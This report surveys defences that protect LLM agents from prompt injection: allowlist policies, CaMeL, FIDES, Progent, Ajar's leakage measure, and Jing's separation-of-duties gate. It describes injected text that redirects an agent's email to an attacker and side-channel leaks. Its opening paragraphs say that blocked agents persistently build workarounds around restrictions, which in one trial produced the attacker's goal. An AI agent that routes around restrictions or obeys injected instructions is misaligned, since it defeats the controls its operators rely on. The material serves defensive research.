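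Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents seldom gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. On the two tasks the researchers studied closely, the median cost of a run about tripled, even on the one where success didn't fall. Nearly all the extra cost came from agents building a way around the restriction, such as compiling a tool from source because they couldn't install it normally.

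Such persistence is useful when the workaround is legitimate, but it also means an agent will keep trying other routes after being blocked. In Qwen Code's allowlist trial, this persistence led to the result the attacker wanted.

Before deploying an agent, a company can estimate where a policy will cause most of the failures by running known solutions to typical tasks under that policy, without paying for any model. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, the standard solution failed and the researchers had to write a new one. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

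The 7.4-point loss on solvable tasks is much smaller than the 24.5-point loss from network isolation in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, but the two studies used different tasks and models, and network isolation blocked a package registry that the *HarnessSecurity-Bench* tasks required. The 205 approved domains included the main registries, along with code-hosting and cloud services that can also receive data. The wider list preserved more of the agents' work, but it probably also left more ways for data to get out. Davidovich and colleagues measured the policy's "performance cost" but not how many attacks it would stop.

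## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

An allowlist applies the same rule to a request whether the user or a stranger prompted it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind proposed in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, distinguishes the two cases by tracking where each piece of data came from and checking that history before the agent acts. It lets the agent keep all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It also doesn't have to recognise an attack, which the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests failed to do.

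### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL grew out of the Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them.

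CaMeL's authors found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans four steps:

1. Find the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the address and the document's name.
3. Fetch the document.
4. Send it to the address.

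Someone who can edit the notes can add text that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one step at a time. The privileged model writes the plan in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so an address extracted from the notes is as untrusted as the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy.

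| Part of the task | Can text in the notes change it? | Where the policy steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | No, the plan was complete before the agent opened the notes | Not needed |
| The address | Yes | Sending requires a trusted recipient or the user's approval |
| Which document the agent fetches | Yes | A rule about permitted readers can stop it from reaching someone not entitled to it |

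CaMeL still allows some mistakes. If the altered notes name a different document that Bob may also read, the agent sends him the wrong document without breaking any rule. If the system doesn't recognize the address, the user has to decide whether it is Bob's. A company could spare the user that decision by having the agent look up Bob's address in the staff directory, which outsiders can't edit.

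Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, have the same limit, because a payment command still sends money to whatever account number somebody typed. CaMeL therefore needs policies on data as well as a fixed plan.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Text that the agent reads can't cause a tool call that the privileged model didn't plan, and no planned call runs unless it satisfies the policy or a person approves it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the conditions for guarantees of this kind:

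- The user is honest, and the request contains no attacker's text.
- The privileged model and the tools are trustworthy.
- Every piece of data starts with the right label.
- The policies forbid what they ought to forbid.
- The quarantined model's answers don't determine which steps run.

CaMeL's guarantee covers attacks but not ordinary errors. The privileged model can still write a plan that doesn't match the user's request, and the interpreter will run it if the policy allows each step.

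The condition about labels may be the hardest to meet. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compared seven designs that check actions outside the model and found that none specified well enough how data gets its first label. In a real mail system, somebody has to decide whether to trust the sender's address, the subject line and a summary from another agent, and a wrong decision undermines every later check.

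### Cost and adoption

Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original AgentDojo tests, an agent running on OpenAI's o3, a model now long out of date, completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Later work found larger drops in task completion in some settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the current version of CaMeL's released code on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks. Completion fell from 86.6% to 64.9% on Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 77.3% to 73.2%, a difference of four tasks, on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Using a newer model therefore doesn't necessarily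 reduce the drop.

AgentDojo may also be too easy a test of usefulness. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change more as the agent works. With every defence it tested on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended, and most of the defences kept attack success very low partly by blocking legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues note that AgentDyn also covers CaMeL and Progent, and documents difficulty in assigning suitable policies.

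*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a successor that replaces CaMeL's interpreter with one whose security properties have been proved by computer. An agent built this way, with its checks always on, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Those two attacks may have succeeded because the policy permitted them, which a proof about how labels spread can't rule out.

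Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding an agent around CaMeL's interpreter. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) makes a similar point about a related design, in which unprivileged agents turn untrusted text into restricted data types for privileged ones. Developers have to build that separation into each application, so a platform can't easily supply it to everyone. The privileged agent may also do worse at its task because the restricted data leaves out useful context.

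### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

CaMeL is poorly suited to the employee's request that the mail assistant answer whatever it can, because the assistant can't know whether it needs the orders file until it reads the mail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies this as a limit of all two-model designs, which can't solve a task when the untrusted data itself sets out the required steps.

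Microsoft's FIDES relaxes the fixed plan. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y).$$

A draft that combines the confidential orders file with a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read both may receive it.

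Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. For outgoing data, Kolluri and colleagues require only one of these conditions to be met. This lets an employee deliberately share a file with someone new, while an attacker who influences the agent can send data only to people already entitled to it.

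These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because one untrusted email in its input makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planning model can read a variable's contents. Doing so marks the model's whole input as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text. To handle a possible meeting request, for example, it first gets a yes or no on whether the email contains one. This single bit of information is the email's only influence on the plan. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and names into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading.

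An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among five types of customer question carries at most about 2.3 bits. That is far too little to contain a new instruction, but a wrong answer can still do harm, depending on what it triggers. For example, a false "yes" to whether a customer wants to cancel an order could cancel an order the customer meant to keep.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without restricting answers to fixed options. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. Hiding the data therefore mattered mainly for how much useful work the agent could still do under the policies:

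| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Tasks completed by ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks completed by FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose plan depends on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

FIDES fell furthest behind the unprotected agent in banking and Slack (workplace chat), where plans most often depend on data. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocked these by design. In travel, the policies barely restricted the ordinary agent, but FIDES did worse because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

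Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, that gives the planning model the policies so it can avoid breaking them. It also lets the user endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of answering ten prompts, and the agent can do them all. That one decision matters far more, because an injection in an endorsed email becomes a trusted instruction.

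### Progent's shrinking permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without tracking where data came from. A Progent policy lists the permitted tools and the arguments each may take, and blocks everything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model can then propose changes to the policy as results come in.

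Ordinary software compares each proposal with the current policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

Any proposal that would permit something new needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance. Proposals that only remove permissions don't need approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to expand and somebody must approve the change. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy automatically narrows to that one recipient. If the agent then reads a malicious instruction to forward the whole inbox, it would need a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

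Progent handles the request about Bob less well. Its first policy has to allow email to an address that nobody has looked up yet. If the notes contain an attacker's address, limiting the policy to that address counts as narrowing it and needs no approval. CaMeL would still treat the address as untrusted because it came from the notes.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on useful work. But the approver in that test accepted every expansion of permissions, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies, not the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. Attack success was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged and zero when a person reviewed every policy. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

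Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL or FIDES because it can work as a proxy in front of an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues found that it withstood one adaptive attack on a small model, but they consider this result too limited to establish that such defences are robust. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack in their study fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

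### Objections and the designers' replies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires this of users. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the two basic policies in FIDES are enough for most practical uses. Relying on those two reduces the writing, but somebody still has to label the data and decide which actions are consequential. Progent has a model write its policies, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead this model to loosen them. Writing the policies by hand is also error-prone, and Progent's protection depends on their quality.

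The CaMeL paper acknowledges confirmation fatigue as another drawback. Kolluri and colleagues respond that critics compare these designs with an agent that never asks for approval, although real agents often ask before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asks before every such action needed 48.2 approvals on average over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 and FIDES 36.8. These figures measure only how often people have to answer, because the researchers assumed that they answer correctly. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that asking less often won't be enough by itself.

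Side channels can reveal private data through an agent's behaviour even when the agent never sends the data itself. For example, if an agent visits a supplier's website only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier can learn something about the budget from whether the visit happens. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES guarantees protection only against direct flows of data. They argue that preventing indirect flows too would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. Accepting indirect leaks is reasonable for most office work, though a patient attacker might gather a secret from many small signals.

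False content can also mislead a person without changing the agent's actions. A planted sentence might make the quarantined model summarise a supplier's poor safety record as excellent, and the agent would deliver that summary as planned. CaMeL does not aim to prevent this kind of harm, and Shi and colleagues leave it to defences inside the model. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted as well. That would stop the agent from sending anyone summaries of outside mail, which is often the reason for having the agent.

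None of these designs protects a deceived user in general, because all of them treat the user's request as trusted. In Anthropic's February exercise, CaMeL would have turned the employee's pasted task into a program that included the theft as a planned step. CaMeL's policy could still have blocked the transfer, but only if the company had restricted where credentials may go even when the user asks. Progent supports such rules by letting an organisation set fixed policies that task-specific policies cannot override.

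### How much unneeded privilege remains

An attack success rate counts only what an agent did, so a defence can score well because the model never tried the harmful action. In September 2026, Sharma and colleagues introduced Ajar, a tool that proposes actions to the defence directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, it generates tool calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow. Its main measure is

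$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{total weight of unneeded calls allowed}}{\text{total weight of unneeded calls tested}}.$$

The weight is 1 for an unnecessary read, 3 for a reversible action that affects others, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects others or moves money.

Neither Progent nor CaMeL distinguished the right amount from wrong ones in a task where a landlord's notice raises the rent by 100 and the agent has to change a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but also payments of 0, 0.01 and 12,000. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the correct one, probably because the figure came from a file that an attacker could have edited.

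In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit each call, and AC4A enforces access rules that a model writes for each task.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
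| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The confidence intervals for the first four defences overlap, so their leakage rates don't establish a ranking. The defences differ much more in how many tasks they let the agent complete. Progent did not reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points with about the same leakage. For comparison, allowing each task's required tools with any arguments would leak 35.5%, and allowing only a nearly perfect list of exact arguments would leak 0.2%.

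Auto mode allowed more unneeded calls than the others, but its classifier is meant to block dangerous actions, and many unneeded calls are harmless. Progent's figure counts each call once, at the earliest point where Ajar proposed it. When Sharma and colleagues instead tested every call at every stage of a task, Progent let through only 3.4%, because its policy tightens as the agent works.

In Ajar's evaluation, CaMeL would have allowed the calls needed for 16 of AgentDojo's 609 attacks, compared with 34 for Progent. These attacks didn't succeed in practice, since Ajar never runs the agent. Ajar had to supply the history of each value for CaMeL, and used the most permissive label when an attacker's text appeared in several places, which may have overstated CaMeL's leakage. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on Ajar's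 rules.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

CaMeL guards against untrusted data, but an agent can propose a harmful action without having read any. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) therefore assumes that the agent itself may be hostile and divides its work among four roles. A planner proposes actions, a gate checks them against fixed rules, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. The term "separation of duties" comes from accounting, where the person who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it.

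Jing's September 2026 study tested 117 attempts to disguise forbidden commands and 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox caused the last drop and all the false blocks. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the session's working folder. Matching the two sets of limits would prevent some of the false blocks. The false-block rate is imprecise because it is based on only six tasks.

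The results in the last row come from a simulated sandbox. When Jing reran some of the attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%), but often not the ones the simulation had predicted. Removing the real sandbox let through 45 of 88 attempts that it had otherwise stopped. All the attack success rates count requests for human approval as granted, so they would be lower with a careful reviewer.

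Testing also exposed four defects that design reviews had missed. One early version tied an approval to the description of an action, so a file could change between approval and execution. Jing fixed this by tying the approval to the file's exact contents, which raised the share of attacks on the approval process that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version accepted the same approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid for one use. The audit log lost 31% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once, so Jing made them take turns.

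Jing's gate and CaMeL's interpreter would fail on different requests. The gate could stop a deceived employee's task from deleting a protected file, because its rules apply no matter who makes the request. But if those rules allow the mail assistant to open the orders file and send mail, the gate has no record that a stranger's email supplied the recipient's address. CaMeL keeps that record, but it treats the employee's request as trusted, even if the employee has been deceived.
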